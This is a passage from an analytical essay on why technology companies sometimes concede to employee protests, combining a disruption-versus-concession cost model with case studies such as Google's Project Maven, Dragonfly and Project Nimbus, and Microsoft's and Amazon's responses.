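where D is the disruption cost and C the concession cost, both as managers estimate them. The disruption cost can be broken down further:

D = nR + mL + H

Here n is the number of people who would leave over the dispute, R the cost of replacing each of them, m the months of delay, L the loss per month and H the harm to reputation and recruitment.

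All the figures in this example are invented. A government contract will bring in $60 million and cost $40 million to deliver, so dropping it means losing $20 million in profit. Managers put the risk to the company's other government business at $5 million and the cost of encouraging more protests at another $5 million. That makes C, the cost of conceding, $30 million.

In one version, 3,000 employees sign a petition, and managers expect 30 of them to leave. In the other, nobody signs anything, but the eight engineers who built the system say they will resign rather than work on the contract. They also maintain the company's main product, and without them its next release would be nine months late.

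| | Petition with 3,000 signatures | Eight engineers threaten to resign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Departures | 30 × $200,000 = $6m | 8 × $1m = $8m |
| Delay | None | 9 months × $3m = $27m |
| Reputation and recruitment | $4m | None |
| Disruption cost | $10m | $35m |
| Concession cost | $30m | $30m |
| Prediction | Carries on | Gives way |

The petition could succeed by itself only if managers expected more than 130 signers to leave. The eight engineers matter more because they are pivotal workers. Only they know how to finish the product, so they can delay it, while even a thousand signatures from the sales department can't. Struben and Lee (2018), in *Collective Action, Networks, and Critical Mass for Market Formation*, point out that models of collective action usually treat contributions as interchangeable, although many causes need different contributions from different people.

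Most of the engineers' power comes from their work on other projects. If they worked only on the disputed contract, their departure might end the contract, but the company would then lose the $20 million whether it conceded or not. Their threat to leave would work mainly by making the contract less worth defending.

The engineers' advantage is also fragile because it depends on managers believing they will leave. If managers see only an even chance that the eight will go, the expected cost of disruption falls to $17.5 million, and the company does not concede. Conceding becomes cheaper only when managers are more than about 86 percent sure.

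Other employees may want the contract. *Internal Disagreement and Disruptive Technologies*, which models companies deciding whether to adopt a technology that divides their staff, finds that when some employees resist a change, others are often resentful if it doesn't happen. If dropping the contract would drive away colleagues who cost $6 million to replace, C rises to $36 million and the engineers lose. With the two costs so close, managers would probably waver, offering the eight a transfer while quietly looking for replacements.

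### Leaving and speaking up

The two kinds of pressure in this example are usually called voice and exit, terms the economist Albert Hirschman introduced. In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, he defined voice as complaining while staying in an organisation, in the hope of improving it, and exit as leaving. A petition is voice, but managers will take it more seriously if they think employees may then leave.

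Employees who leave, though, can no longer press the company from inside. If the 30 strongest objectors resign over one contract, the next contract may meet less opposition. A believable threat to leave can therefore achieve more than leaving, and managers have some reason to let their critics leave.

Exit doesn't always weaken voice. Hirschman (1993) described how emigration and street protest together brought down East Germany's government in 1989, after decades in which people had mostly treated them as alternatives. Blocking exit can also backfire. In Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, leaders who suppress exit concede less to individual members but make the members more likely to find a common voice. Unvested shares, which discourage employees from leaving, may have some of this effect at technology companies.

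### When early joiners matter

Granovetter's model covers how many people join, but not how much each additional person achieves. Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985), in *A Theory of the Critical Mass*, called the relationship between participation and results the production function and showed that it determines what early joiners contribute.

One of their examples is residents calling city hall about a pothole. In a middle-class neighbourhood, the first call gives a 40 percent chance of a repair, and further calls raise it to 70, 80, 85 and then 88 percent. In a poor neighbourhood with little political influence, 20 calls give a 1 percent chance and 40 give 10 percent, but 60 worry the officials enough to raise it to 90 percent.

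In their model, a person contributes when

P′(r) > k/V

where P′(r) is the increase in the chance of success from one more contribution after r have been made, k is what the contribution costs that person, and V is what success is worth to them. Suppose k/V is 3.5 percent for everybody. Four people in the middle-class neighbourhood will call, and the rest will leave it to them, because a fifth call adds only three points. In the poor neighbourhood nobody calls at all, even though each of the last 20 calls would add four points on average.

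The middle-class curve is decelerating. Such efforts start easily, but each contribution gives the next person less reason to contribute. On an accelerating curve like the poor neighbourhood's, early contributors achieve almost nothing directly, but the effort can't succeed without them. Once their contributions get it past the flat part of the curve, joining becomes worthwhile for others, and each person who joins gives more people a reason to follow.

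Someone with an unusually large stake can get a group through the early stage, when contributions achieve little. Oliver and colleagues imagined 1,000 homeowners who would each lose $20,000 if the local school closed, and a $100,000 lawsuit that would save it. No single homeowner would pay for the whole lawsuit, but a developer with 50 unsold houses there would lose $1 million if the school closed, and so would gain by paying the entire bill.

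Either curve could describe the eight engineers. If each is the only expert on one component, the first resignation causes most of the damage. If they can cover for one another, the company will hardly notice the first three resignations, and nobody will want to go first. Oliver and colleagues thought contracts were best suited to accelerating cases like this second one, and the engineers could use conditional pledges in the same way.

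The model assumes everyone knows the shape of the curve, but employees rarely know how close managers are to giving way. They may give up while still on the flat part, just before the protest would have started to work.

### What has moved companies

Evidence from boycotts suggests that publicity can matter more than numbers. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) studied boycotts that major US newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Of the 144 companies in the sample, 53 conceded, according to a summary by King's business school quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. Companies were more likely to concede when the boycott received a lot of media attention, especially if their reputation had already declined. An earlier fall in sales made no significant difference.

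King later said that media attention predicted success better than the number of petition signatures, according to Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017). He also wondered whether companies might do better to wait, since the news moves on quickly.

A success rate of 37 percent probably overstates how often boycotts succeed, because the sample leaves out those that newspapers ignored. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) summarises King's later research on 133 boycotts of 177 companies. About a quarter of the boycotts won a concession, and the targeted companies' share prices fell by an average of 0.7 percent for each day of national coverage. Reporters may also give more space to disputes that a company already seems likely to lose, in which case coverage is partly a sign of success rather than its cause.

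The findings on reputation are mixed. In the 2008 study, companies with strong reputations tended to hold out. In the later study, highly regarded companies attracted 4.4 times as much coverage as unranked ones, and King advised them to concede early. A much-admired AI company could therefore be easy or hard to pressure into conceding.

Companies can also repair their image without granting the demand. *Keeping Up Appearances*, by King and a co-author, describes firms increasing their social-responsibility activity in response to activism. A company facing a staff letter might similarly publish new ethical principles while going ahead with the contract.

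A chief executive's politics may matter too. Briscoe, Chin and Hambrick (2014), in *CEO ideology as an element of the corporate opportunity structure*, examined when employees of major companies formed lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender groups between 1985 and 2004, when doing so was risky. They found that groups were more likely to form under chief executives whose political donations suggested they were liberal, particularly if those executives were powerful. This is evidence about when employees dare to organise, but their employers may still have refused what they asked for.

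In *Organizational Political Ideology and Corporate Openness to Social Activism*, Gupta and Briscoe (2020) studied 558 protests against Fortune 500 companies from 2001 to 2015 and found that liberal-leaning companies conceded more, even after allowing for the politics of the issue. The effect was stronger where a company's politics differed from those of its industry or local community, so political leaning may not help much in distinguishing between liberal technology companies in San Francisco.

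### When to expect a concession

These models and findings suggest six conditions that should make a company more likely to give way. To test them fairly, a researcher has to measure each condition before learning how the dispute ended.

| Condition | Why it should help | What to check beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The protesters have scarce skills | Raises the disruption cost | How long the company took to fill similar jobs |
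| The contract is small | Lowers the concession cost | Its share of the company's profit |
| The leadership is divided | Gives protesters allies who think conceding is cheaper | Disagreements among executives before the protest |
| The press covers the dispute | Raises the disruption cost | Number of national news stories before the decision |
| No rival is ready to take the work | Lowers the concession cost | Whether other companies bid for it |
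| The demand is cheap to grant | Lowers the concession cost | Whether the company could comply without losing a customer or product |

If companies dropped large contracts when easily replaced staff protested as often as they dropped small ones when pivotal workers did, that would cast serious doubt on the cost model.

Of these conditions, press attention has the best evidence, though it comes from boycotts by outsiders. There is less evidence that a divided leadership matters, since Biggs and Andrews found that sympathetic members of the white elite made no significant difference to desegregation.

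The absence of a rival could work against the protesters. If nobody else can do the work, a company that concedes has less to fear from competitors, but its customer has more reason to retaliate. When the customer is a government that can also regulate the company or cancel its other contracts, retaliation may do more harm than losing business to a competitor would.

### The fear of a precedent

Managers sometimes have a reason to refuse even a demand that would cost little to meet, because giving way may encourage others. For example, staff might want the company to drop a contract worth $1 million in profit, while managers think that agreeing would encourage five more campaigns, each with an even chance of costing $20 million. The expected cost of the precedent would then be $50 million, far more than the profit lost on the contract.

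The fear that conceding invites more campaigns has some basis. Kellogg Insight, the business school's research magazine, reports that activism increasingly gave activists access to companies. In one study, the share of companies with a social responsibility committee rose from about 13 to 28 percent between 1993 and 2009. But refusing may not prevent the next campaign either, since Tan, Luka and Mazo found that protests over social issues made later labour organising more likely.

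Fear of precedent is also a suspect explanation, because it can be made to fit any refusal after the event. Internal messages might show that managers worried more about the next demand than this one. Without them, a researcher could look at how the company treats the same request in other circumstances. Fear of precedent is plausible if the company refuses its staff but agrees when a large customer asks, or if it waits until the protest is over and then drops the contract for "business reasons". If it also refuses the customer, managers probably just want to keep the contract.

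## Google's Project Maven and the protests of 2018 and 2019

Google's dispute over Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, is the best-known case of employees getting a technology company to give up military work. Leaked emails also show what managers wrote to one another before the protest began, which outsiders rarely get to read.

### The contract

Maven began in April 2017, when a US deputy defence secretary approved a plan to run drone footage through image-recognition software (Kraus, 2026, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*). The military was filming far more than its analysts could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) mentions five people who stared at drone feeds all day and still missed a lot. The software picked out people, vehicles and other objects for a human to check.

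Google signed up to Project Maven in September 2017 for 18 months. It worked through a Virginia company, ECS Federal, on terms that stopped the Pentagon from publicising Google's role without Google's consent. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) reports emails from that month in which Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million for Google. She expected spending to reach $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept took that figure as Google's future revenue, but she may have meant the Pentagon's budget for all of Maven.

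Google also hoped that Maven would lead to other business. Executives linked it to what became JEDI (the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure), a $10 billion Pentagon contract for cloud computing. The Pentagon was also speeding up the security certification that Google needed to sell cloud services to the government, which Black called "priceless". Managers therefore had reason to estimate the concession cost at well above $15 million.

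They worried about publicity too. Fei-Fei Li, the cloud division's chief scientist, warned that the deal would be "red meat to the media". Black expected the news to get out eventually and suggested that Google announce it on its own terms. Google kept quiet, and when staff found out five months later, many were angry about the secrecy as well as the contract.

### From nine engineers to nearly 5,000 signatures

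Several senior engineers objected internally before most of their colleagues had heard of Maven. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), nine engineers in the cloud division refused early that year to build an air gap, a security feature that keeps one customer's data on physically separate hardware. The feature would have helped Google win sensitive military contracts. One source said that Urs Hölzle, the company's top technical executive, agreed to postpone it. Another said the engineers got its scope reduced.

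Late in February, word of Maven spread on Google's internal message boards, and in March Gizmodo and The Intercept reported the contract. Diane Greene, who ran the cloud division, defended the contract and told staff it was worth only $9 million. *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019) describes a weekly all-hands meeting at which an employee said she had left the Defense Department to avoid contributing to military technology. She asked how she could let management know that this was not okay. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin replied that being able to ask was itself a powerful voice, but his answer didn't satisfy the staff.

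A group of employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel Maven and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) reproduces the letter. The organisers made sure that somebody asked about Maven at every weekly meeting, kept count of the people who quit over it, handed out stickers and made mocking memes. Google's tens of thousands of internal message boards and mailing lists already gave its staff most of what they needed to create common knowledge.

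The letter reached the *New York Times* in April. Google responded that most people had signed before it could explain the contract, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The business of war*. In mid-May Gizmodo (2018) reported nearly 4,000 signatures, equal to about 5 percent of full-time staff, and the total eventually approached 5,000. Executives had meanwhile held three town halls on the ethics of AI, but they don't seem to have persuaded the protesters.

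About a dozen employees had resigned or were resigning by then, the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Some objected to AI in drone warfare, and others to executives who no longer seemed to listen. One told Gizmodo that they could not in good faith recommend anyone join Google, a moral complaint that could also hurt recruitment. More than 700 academics signed their own letter.

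On June 1 Greene told her division that the contract would lapse in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven", as Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported. Six days later Google published its AI Principles, which ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violates international norms, but allowed other military work.

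Both demands therefore ended in partial concessions. Google let the contract run for nine more months instead of cancelling it, and its policy covered much less than the letter had asked for. (Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025.)

### What moved Google

In mid-May, with nearly 4,000 signatures against it, Google was still defending the contract. It backed down about two weeks later, when the petition had only slightly more signatures. The press coverage, however, had changed. Reporters had written about the resignations, the *New York Times* had obtained internal emails, and The Intercept had published the $250 million figure the day before Greene's announcement.

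Greene also pointed to publicity, telling staff that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to the Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). She may have been telling unhappy staff what they wanted to hear. Li's email is better evidence because she wrote it before anyone had signed anything.

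The last leak probably came too late to decide the outcome. Google had told the *New York Times* earlier that week that its forthcoming principles would rule out AI in weapons. But the fear of leaks had constrained managers for months. On June 8 Greene admitted to staff that her $9 million figure was wrong. She wrote that she hadn't corrected it earlier because the correction would have leaked and started another "press cycle".

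Leaks also hurt the organisers by reducing some of the open discussion that had helped staff organise. When somebody relayed an all-hands meeting live to a *New York Times* reporter that August, one employee swore at the unknown leaker and colleagues applauded. Colin McMillen, an engineer who later left, told Kowitt that nothing of interest would be said at those meetings again.

The signatures still mattered, because much of the story was that thousands of Google employees objected. Amazon is a rough comparison. According to the leaked emails, it also had some Maven-related work, but it faced no comparable staff revolt over Maven and carried on. That suggests the revolt made a difference, although Google also had more of an image to protect. The employees made this point in their letter, writing that Google's motto, "Don't Be Evil", and its billions of users set it apart from Microsoft and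 Amazon (quoted in Common Dreams, 2018).

The nine engineers were less pivotal than their later fame suggests, because an air gap isn't very difficult to build and Google could easily have given the job to others. Their refusal may have mattered more as an example. Current and former employees told Bloomberg that it was a catalyst for the larger protests, though they spoke anonymously and may well have been sympathetic to the nine. Hölzle's response would also have shown colleagues that refusing could work.

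Pichai later played down the letter. "We don't run the company by referendum," he said, adding that he had listened to people who were actually building AI. He had an obvious reason to say so, but if he was telling the truth, a few researchers with scarce skills influenced him more than thousands of signatures did, as the cost model predicts.

There is less evidence that a divided leadership helped the protesters. The emails The Intercept published show executives disagreeing about whether to announce the contract, but not about whether to take it.

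Giving way was also a smaller sacrifice than it might seem from the $250 million figure, which would have been less than 0.2 percent of the roughly $137 billion that Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in during 2018. Google broke no agreement with the Pentagon by letting the contract expire, and it stayed free to bid for JEDI. It had also gained a mid-level government certification in March, which was part of what it had wanted from Maven.

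### Who took over the work

Google didn't cut all its ties with Maven. In March 2019 The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, a senior vice president, said that an unnamed technology company would take over the work, using Google's basic cloud computing service for some of it, and that Google's ethics reviewers had approved the arrangement. According to Kraus, the Maven team also kept using Google's algorithms, which another company maintained until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended its military work. Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018, Microsoft and Amazon took* reported that Microsoft and Amazon stepped in as well.

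Palantir, a data-analysis company that already worked for the military, benefited most from Google's decision not to renew its Maven contract. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel in charge of Maven, had wanted Google to build what Manson calls "a kind of Google Earth for war", a digital map where officers could click on a target. When Google wouldn't renew, he called Palantir. One member of the project said that Maven revived the company.

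A five-year contract extended Palantir's version, the Maven Smart System, to thousands of users at five military commands (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). In March 2026 the Pentagon made it an official programme with stable funding (DefenseScoop 2026). By then it was the US military's main AI system and was in use in the war against Iran.

The protest changed who did the work, but the Pentagon still got its system. The protest may have caused some delay, and a member of the Maven team has claimed that this delay led to deaths, because better AI would have prevented the American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. That claim is hard to assess, since nobody used Maven in that strike and the project's early detections were wrong more than half the time.

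Google gave in to the protesters over Project Maven even though its rivals were ready to take the contract, which should have made conceding harder. The rivals' readiness therefore mainly reduced what the protesters achieved.

### The JEDI bid

On October 8, 2018, days before bids were due, Google dropped out of the competition for JEDI. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI Principles and that it lacked certifications that parts of the contract required, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon’s $10 billion cloud-computing race*.

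The certifications were probably the bigger obstacle. Google had clearance for "moderate" security, while Amazon and Microsoft had higher clearances, Firstpost noted. Google also told reporters that it would have bid for parts of the contract if the Pentagon had split it among several suppliers (Silicon Republic, *No return to JEDI as Google walks away from $10bn Pentagon cloud*). In December 2022, the Pentagon divided a $9 billion cloud contract among four companies, including Google.

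Google therefore gave up a bid it would probably have lost. Staff pressure may still have contributed, since the nine engineers had delayed a feature required for such work. But the Maven letter hadn't asked Google to stay out of JEDI, so the withdrawal can't be judged against a written demand. That October, some Microsoft employees published an open letter asking their company not to bid. Microsoft bid anyway and won the contract in 2019.

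### Dragonfly and the strike fund

In August 2018 The Intercept revealed that Google was working on Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Google had closed its Chinese search engine in 2010, partly over censorship, and some employees considered that decision central to the company's character. Others supported a return. About 1,400 employees signed an internal letter asking for more transparency and a say in ethical reviews. Several resigned, including the research scientist Jack Poulson, who believed he was the sixth or seventh to give Dragonfly as a reason.

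In November staff published a second letter, joining Amnesty International in asking Google to cancel Dragonfly. According to a copy at Canal Meio, they warned that the project would enable censorship and government disinformation, and described a year of disappointments that included Maven. More than 700 people eventually signed. In Lohmann's model, a fall from 1,400 signatures to 700 would be bad news for organisers, but this time the names were public, so signing was riskier.

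Liz Fong-Jones, a Google engineer, then offered to match up to $100,000 in colleagues' pledges to a strike fund, and they pledged at least that much within a day. A fund like this lowers the cost of striking, which lowers people's thresholds for taking part, particularly for those who can't afford to lose pay. It is also harder for managers to dismiss than a petition, because its supporters have promised money.

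The strike never happened. By the end of the year Google had told everyone on Dragonfly it was reassigning them, and in December Pichai told Congress there were no plans to launch in China, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

On the scale of outcomes, the demand to cancel Dragonfly ended in a full concession. The strike fund wasn't the only cause. Politicians had attacked the project for months, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had criticised companies that would work in China but not for the US military. Google hadn't launched anything, so it had no Chinese search revenue to lose, and it had always described the project as exploratory. The AI Principles probably helped as well. Dragonfly seemed to violate several of them, as Data Center Dynamics pointed out, so staff could hold Google to a promise it had made under pressure over Maven a few months earlier.

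### Twenty thousand people in a week

The largest protest of the period was about Google's handling of sexual misconduct, not AI. In late October 2018, the *New York Times* reported that Google had paid a former executive, Andy Rubin, a $90 million exit package despite a sexual misconduct accusation that the company considered credible. Rubin disputed the report. A week later, on November 1, 20,000 people in 50 cities walked out, about four times as many as signed the Maven letter.

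This cascade was faster because the article created common knowledge at once, a short walkout carried little risk, and few people at Google wanted to defend the payment. The organisers also had practice. Meredith Whittaker, who ran Google's Open Research group and helped organise the walkout, had taken part in the resistance to both Maven and Dragonfly.

The timing may have helped too. A hundred people left the Tokyo office at 11:10 in the morning, workers in New York followed thirteen hours later, and the last group walked out in Sydney after 25 hours. People in later time zones could see that others had already left, but most had probably decided beforehand, so the walkout is weak evidence for Granovetter's round-by-round process.

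By February 2019 Google had ended forced arbitration for its employees, but it refused the organisers' demand for an employee representative on the board. In April it disbanded a new advisory council on AI after staff objected to one member, the head of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Google lost no customers over either concession.

### Why Microsoft and Amazon refused

In February 2019 more than 250 Microsoft employees signed a letter asking the company to stop developing weapons technology and to cancel a $479 million army contract for headsets based on HoloLens, which overlays digital images on what the wearer sees. Within days the chief executive, Satya Nadella, refused, saying that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect them. In 2021 the army agreed a production deal worth up to about $22 billion.

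In June 2018 about 500 Amazon employees asked the company to stop selling Rekognition, its face-recognition software, to the police, and to stop providing cloud services to Palantir. Amazon did neither. That October its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, said the country would be in trouble if technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department.

| | Google: Maven | Microsoft: HoloLens | Amazon: Rekognition |
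| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signatures | Nearly 5,000 | More than 250 | About 500 |
| Direct value | $15 million, perhaps far more later | $479 million | Little from police forces |
| Other government business at risk | Small, but Google hoped for more | Large | Large |
| Reputation | "Don't Be Evil" | Established government supplier | Open about military work |
| Response | Partial concession | No change | No change until 2020 |

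Most of the cost conditions support the same conclusion. Microsoft and Amazon already ran separate cloud services for the government and could sell to agencies such as the CIA, so they stood to lose much more business than Google did by upsetting those customers. They also had less to fear from their staff. The HoloLens signers were about 0.2 percent of Microsoft's workforce, and there is no sign that either company expected to lose people it couldn't replace.

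Recruitment may explain part of the gap in signatures. Kowitt describes Amazon as "open and unapologetic" about working with the military, so people who strongly objected to such work may have avoided joining the company. Google had attracted staff with the opposite promise. Its former communications chief, Jessica Powell, told the journalist Casey Newton that activism had been part of the culture from the beginning.

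Rekognition fits the model less well. One sheriff's office in Oregon was paying only a few dollars a month for it, so dropping police customers would have cost Amazon almost nothing directly. Amazon may have feared how other government customers would react, or what its staff would ask for next. It may also have seen no need to give way to 500 people. Three companies are too few, and differ in too many ways, for anyone to say which difference mattered most.

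In June 2020, Amazon suspended police sales for one year, saying this would give Congress time to pass rules, and it later extended the pause indefinitely. IBM had just limited its own sales, and Microsoft did the same within days. Nothing suggested that Amazon's staff had suddenly gained bargaining power. Employee pressure had differed greatly among the three companies, so the cause was probably something that affected all of them at once, such as the protests over George Floyd's murder.

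### How workers' power looked in 2019

Google was still pursuing military work and had turned down the walkout's most ambitious demand, though to some observers its staff seemed to have won. In a history of the period in Wired, quoted by PJ Media, Nitasha Tiku described the company as "seemingly powerless against groups of employees", on the left and the right, who could use its public image against it. That description overstated the employees' power even at the time.

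Managers told Kowitt that the activists were a small but vocal group who didn't speak for everyone. The annual staff survey had evidence for both sides. Confidence in Pichai and his team had fallen by 18 percentage points in a year, more than a handful of activists could account for, but it was still 74 percent.

Whittaker defended the protests, saying she saw few other structures "checking tech power". She left Google in 2019, after most of the walkout's other organisers had gone. In a farewell note published by Boing Boing, she urged colleagues to keep going because there was only a short time to build real guardrails before AI became part of the infrastructure.

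## Dismissals, labour law and government contracts, 2019 to 2025

By the time Whittaker left Google in 2019, its managers had begun to remove some of the conditions that had helped the 2018 protests spread. Over the next six years, Google restricted internal discussion, and Google and Microsoft together dismissed dozens of protesters. Dismissals make joining a protest riskier, and restrictions on discussion make it harder for employees to see how many colleagues have joined.

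### Quieter message boards

In August 2019 Google published new rules for conversations among staff. The company wrote that sharing ideas helped build community but "disrupting the workday to have a raging debate over politics" did not (Morris, 2019, *Google Cracks Down on Internal Political Debates*). The rules also warned against "false or misleading statements about Google's products or business", HR Dive reported. That warning was the bigger problem for organisers, because an employee who suspects that a product will help a government spy on people often can't prove it, and the documents that would settle the matter may be off limits.

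Google's thousands of message boards already had moderators, who did the job alongside their normal work. The company added a team to help them enforce the rules and gave all staff a button for flagging posts, Business Insider reported. It set no fixed penalties, so employees could not easily judge what punishment a post might bring.

That October, Bloomberg reported that a new browser tool would flag any calendar event with more than 100 guests or 10 rooms. Some employees thought Google wanted early warning of protests, while the company said it only wanted to reduce calendar spam. In November Pichai made the weekly all-hands meetings monthly and limited them to products and business. Opponents of Maven had used those meetings to ask about the contract every week in front of their colleagues.

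In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a former employee who resigned over Maven says that Google later closed many of its mailing lists and its internal social network. "It is harder to organize internally now," she said. She had left by then, and Google may have had other reasons, since in 2023 it also withdrew Currents, its social network for workplaces, from paying customers. But the closures would have the same effect on organisers whatever the motive. In the invented company of 1,000, hiding other departments' signatures cut a letter from 450 names to 106.

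Confidentiality rules also discouraged discussion. Google agreed to pay $27 million to settle a California lawsuit over its rules, which a dismissed employee had challenged, according to Semafor's *Google reaches $27 million settlement in case that sparked employee activism*. Most of the money was to go to the state, and around 100,000 employees were to get about $20 to $70 each. A $27 million settlement is unlikely to make a company of Google's size rewrite its rules.

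### The dismissals of 2019

In August 2019 more than 1,000 Google employees signed a petition asking the company not to work for US Customs and Border Protection, the agency enforcing President Trump's border policies. Three engineers, Rebecca Rivers, Paul Duke and Sophie Waldman, had helped organise the opposition after finding internal documents that suggested Google wanted the agency's business. In November Google dismissed them and a fourth activist, Laurence Berland, for what it called "clear and repeated violations" of its data-security rules. The rules barred staff from searching for certain "need to know" documents. Duke later said employees had protested when Google introduced the rules, because they saw that managers might use them against people they disliked.

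Kathryn Spiers lost her job soon afterwards. Google had hired IRI Consultants, a firm that advises employers on keeping unions out, and Spiers wrote a pop-up message for colleagues who visited the firm's website. The message told them they had the right to take part in "protected concerted activities", a phrase from US labour law.

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces that law. Its general counsel chooses which cases to prosecute, and a board of up to five members rules on them. The president appoints the general counsel and the board members, so policy can change after an election.

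In December 2020, under a general counsel appointed by Trump, the National Labor Relations Board accused Google of illegally spying on workers and firing two of them, Berland and Spiers (Abril 2020, *Google illegally fired two activist employees, federal labor board alleges*). Vice's *Here's the NLRB Complaint Alleging Google Illegally Fired and Surveilled Workers* adds that the complaint also covered illegal interrogation. The board rejected the claims of Rivers, Duke and Waldman. Their lawyer said officials had concluded that the law didn't cover a protest about the border agency. Five months later, President Biden's acting general counsel reversed that decision and wrote that Google had "arguably violated" the law by firing all three (BloombergQuint, *Biden Labor Board Counsel Revives Google Illegal Firing Claims*).

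Fortune (2021) reported that Berland settled separately in July 2021. At the trial that began in August, Google's lawyer argued that employees have no right to protest the company's choice of clients. A judge then ordered Google to hand over documents about Project Vivian, its campaign against unionisation. In one document, the company's director of employment law said the aim was to "convince them that unions suck", according to Vice's *Google Settles With 4 Engineers Over Complaint It Fired Them for Organizing*.

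The remaining workers settled in March 2022, before Google's chief legal officer had to testify. None of the dismissed workers got their jobs back, the documents stayed private, and there was no ruling on whether the law protects protests about an employer's clients. The workers' lawyer called the result a triumph, but Spiers, who had wanted to return, said "this is not what worker power looks like". During the two years of litigation, the people she had hoped to organise with had left one by one.

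### Timnit Gebru and the Alphabet Workers Union

On December 2, 2020, the day the NLRB issued its complaint, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI research team, announced that the company had dismissed her too. Managers had told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or remove the Google employees' names from it. She set conditions for complying and said that if Google didn't meet them, she would agree a leaving date. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored relevant work.

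Within weeks, nearly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 academics and other supporters signed a protest letter. They asked managers to explain the decision and commit to research integrity. In a separate letter, Gebru's team demanded her return in a more senior position.

Pichai apologised for the distrust the episode had caused but did not reinstate Gebru. In February 2021 Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. It also promised to change how it handled sensitive departures, which was at most a partial concession on procedure.

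The case shows that scarce skills don't always make someone pivotal. Few people had Gebru's reputation or expertise, but her team studied the risks of Google's products rather than building them, so losing her didn't delay anything the company sold. Samy Bengio, a senior research manager who had supported her, resigned in April, but this didn't change the outcome.

The Alphabet Workers Union went public on January 4, 2021, a month after Gebru's departure, with about 230 members. It had more than 700 within weeks. Her dismissal may have helped recruitment, but organisers had already spent about a year building the union in secret, as the law professor Marion Crain recounts in *Profit, Mission, and Protest at Work* (2024). They wanted an organisation that would keep going between bursts of protest.

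It is a minority union, which means it represents its members without having won a majority vote of the workforce. It can recruit contractors, run campaigns and support members in legal cases, but Google has no duty to bargain with it over the main workforce.

Winning a union vote doesn't guarantee that an employer will bargain. Some writers and design analysts who worked on Google products for the contractor Accenture voted for the Alphabet Workers Union, and the NLRB certified the result in 2023. In April 2026 the board ruled that Google had illegally refused to bargain with them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026). Google argues that it isn't their employer, and the ruling allowed it to make that argument in court.

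### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won a joint $1.2 billion contract, called Project Nimbus, to supply the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI. That October the Guardian published a letter from employees asking both companies to withdraw and to cut ties with the Israeli military. More than 90 people at Google and 300 at Amazon had signed, all anonymously because they feared retaliation. About fifty times as many Google employees had signed the letter against Project Maven.

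Conceding would also have been harder than it was over Maven, because Google could let the Maven contract expire. Israel's finance ministry said the Nimbus contract barred Google and Amazon from shutting off services in response to a boycott or refusing to serve particular parts of the government. Neither company withdrew from the contract.

Protest grew after Israel invaded Gaza in October 2023. In March 2024 Google dismissed an engineer who had shouted down the head of its Israeli business at a conference in New York. On April 16, workers in New York and Sunnyvale, California, held sit-ins lasting nearly ten hours, and police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees (Alba and Love, 2024) and about 20 more the following week.

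The commonly cited total of about 50 dismissals comes from No Tech for Apartheid, the group that organised the sit-ins, and Google declined to confirm it, according to National Review. Claims Journal reports that the workers, in their legal complaint, gave about 50 as the number for a wider group, which included people Google had placed on leave as well as those it had dismissed.

The two sides also disagree about who was dismissed. The campaign said some were only bystanders, but a Google spokesperson said the company had "carefully confirmed and reconfirmed" that everyone it dismissed had taken part in disruption inside its buildings, HR Dive reported. If the campaign is right, the dismissals would have frightened people who meant only to watch.

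Within two weeks, staff asked the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) to intervene. The board's docket for *Google, LLC* (2024) still listed the case as open in May 2026, more than two years later, and Google kept the contract.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

A month after the sit-ins, No Tech for Apartheid and a group of Microsoft employees launched a similar campaign, No Azure for Apartheid, named after Microsoft's cloud-computing service. Their petition asked Microsoft to end its Azure contracts with the Israeli government and to protect employees who spoke up for Palestinians. Microsoft let the petition circulate, but in October 2024 it dismissed two employees who had held a vigil on its campus after security staff told them to move it elsewhere.

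The dispute escalated in 2025:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| April | Two employees interrupt Microsoft's 50th-anniversary celebrations and lose their jobs |
| May | Microsoft says its reviews have found no evidence that Israel used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It dismisses an engineer who interrupts a speech by Nadella and begins blocking internal emails containing words such as "Gaza" |
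| August 6 | The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call report that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, has stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure |
| August 15 | Microsoft orders a new review |
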